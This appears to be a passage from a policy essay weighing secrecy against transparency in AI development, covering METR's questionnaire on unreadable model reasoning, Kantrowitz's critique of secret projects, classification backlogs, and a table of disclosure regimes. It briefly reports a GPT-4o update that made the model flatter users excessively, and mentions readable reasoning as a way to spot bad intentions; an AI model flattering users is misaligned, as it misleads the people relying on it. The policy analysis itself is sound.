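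For a study, METR asked four AI companies whether their models had a design that lets them reason in a form people can't read. All four said no, and METR published the answer. This disclosure about training methods is useful for safety because a readable record of an AI's reasoning can reveal bad intentions, and it would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra says a friend compared METR's questionnaire to checking a building's security by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Cotra would like more assessments in which METR's staff work inside a company, but such access can be narrow. In the first of these assessments, a single METR employee spent three weeks at the company and couldn't tell even a manager how it was going.

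*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar conclusion about research automation. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but argues that better access to companies' data would still make forecasts considerably clearer.

### What secrecy costs

The physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz made the classic argument against secret projects in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*. Outside experts can't correct a secret project, and insiders who think their boss is wrong can't ask those experts for support. Kantrowitz was most concerned about "cherished" errors, which powerful people defend because admitting them would mean losing money or prestige. In open science, critics can attack such errors at conferences and in journals, but in a secret project the more powerful side tends to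 win, whatever the evidence. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, which lets them get worse.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy could work very well for a short time in an open country, because its people would not lose their good habits right away. On this view, the Manhattan Project succeeded partly because it was new. He also cited the NSA's attempts to discourage open research on cryptography in the 1970s. The agency feared that a few academics would publish techniques that other countries' secret agencies would otherwise miss. Kantrowitz asked what American agencies might be missing if that was true.

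The essay gives few examples, and there are obvious counterexamples. Private companies often develop products in secret and do well, and it's hard to show that the NSA or defence contractors got steadily worse over decades of secrecy. AI companies also have customers, who soon complain about a bad product. In 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users excessively, and the company withdrew the update within days of its release. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake earlier. Customers can't report problems with a model that never leaves the company, so Kantrowitz's argument applies best to unreleased models and to safety flaws that customers wouldn't notice.

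Secrecy also concentrates decisions in a small group. The AI Futures Project worries that a company or government could secretly train a model to serve its own interests, and that users would have no way to find out. If training records were public, the company or government would have to hide this from thousands of readers.

Government officials also classify far too much. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that this "undermines the basic trust that the public has in its government". Klein cites a Defense Department commission that called the system overloaded as early as 1956. He also cites Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who four decades later summed up the habits of junior officials as "stamp, stamp, stamp". Officials can get into serious trouble for releasing too much, but rarely for classifying too much. The rules forbid classifying information to hide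 a crime or avoid embarrassment, but only people who can see the document can tell whether someone broke these rules.

The rules normally require a review of classified documents after 25 years. A document about a model from 2026 would be due for review in 2051, which for AI is almost the same as never. The backlog is also growing. President Clinton's library holds 4 terabytes of digital records, and President Obama's holds 250. AI could speed up the reviews, and a State Department tool has already reviewed more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. But officials still have to decide to release the information.

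### The case for secrecy

Secrecy has sometimes worked. For example, IBM's method of attacking ciphers stayed unpublished for 16 years. Even a shorter delay, like the pause in AI codebreaking research that the NSA requested, can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to fix vulnerable systems.

Secrecy can also prevent misuse by people who could never have made the discovery themselves. A small terrorist group, unlike a state with its own laboratories, gains a lot from detailed instructions or a downloadable model without safeguards. Sometimes a warning alone is enough to interest such a group in a weapon. In a 1999 memo, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become interested in biological and chemical weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A company that finds a dangerous new ability in its model should therefore immediately tell the officials and scientists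 who can prepare defences, but it may have good reason to tell everyone else later and in less detail.

Bargaining power is probably the least appreciated benefit of secrecy. If American companies published all their methods before a negotiation over AI, Washington would have less to offer Beijing in return for inspections or a slowdown. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's reply to Krier expected training methods and computing power to be the most valuable things the two sides could offer. Some critics Mowshowitz quotes think China won't accept staying behind and the United States will insist on staying ahead. Sharing methods might be part of a compromise.

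This bargaining power doesn't last, since rivals steal methods or rediscover them. It also requires some openness, because Beijing has little reason to offer anything for methods unless it believes they work. A government that wants to bargain with its companies' lead should want them to publish good evidence of their results but keep their methods secret.

### Matching the information to the regime

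William Colby, a former head of the CIA, proposed releasing what the public needs for political decisions and keeping the technical detail secret, a rule that fits AI fairly well. Klein doubts that officials would follow this rule, because they would be tempted to label anything awkward as technical. That risk is smaller if a law or an outside group decides in advance which facts a company has to publish, such as its best internal test scores and a measure of research speed.

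Classification isn't the best general approach for any of the five kinds of information. It suits narrow findings that an attacker could use immediately, such as the cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026, but even then the people fixing them need to know enough to do so.

| Information | How well secrecy protects it | Regime that best fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Released models' results | Hardly at all | Full publication, apart from private test questions and dangerous answers |
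| Unreleased models' results | Poorly against spies, well against the public | Publish main scores and research speed-up; show the full evidence to outside evaluators and government; delay details of dangerous abilities |
| Training methods | Partly, and usually for a limited time | Keep secret by default; publish facts that matter for safety; let outside evaluators see the rest under confidentiality agreements |
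| Model weights | Best of the five, if the company invests heavily in security | Keep secret; give researchers supervised access; report thefts to government at once |
| Plans | Well for what a company will train, poorly for large buildings | Publish safety plans; report large training runs to government in confidence |
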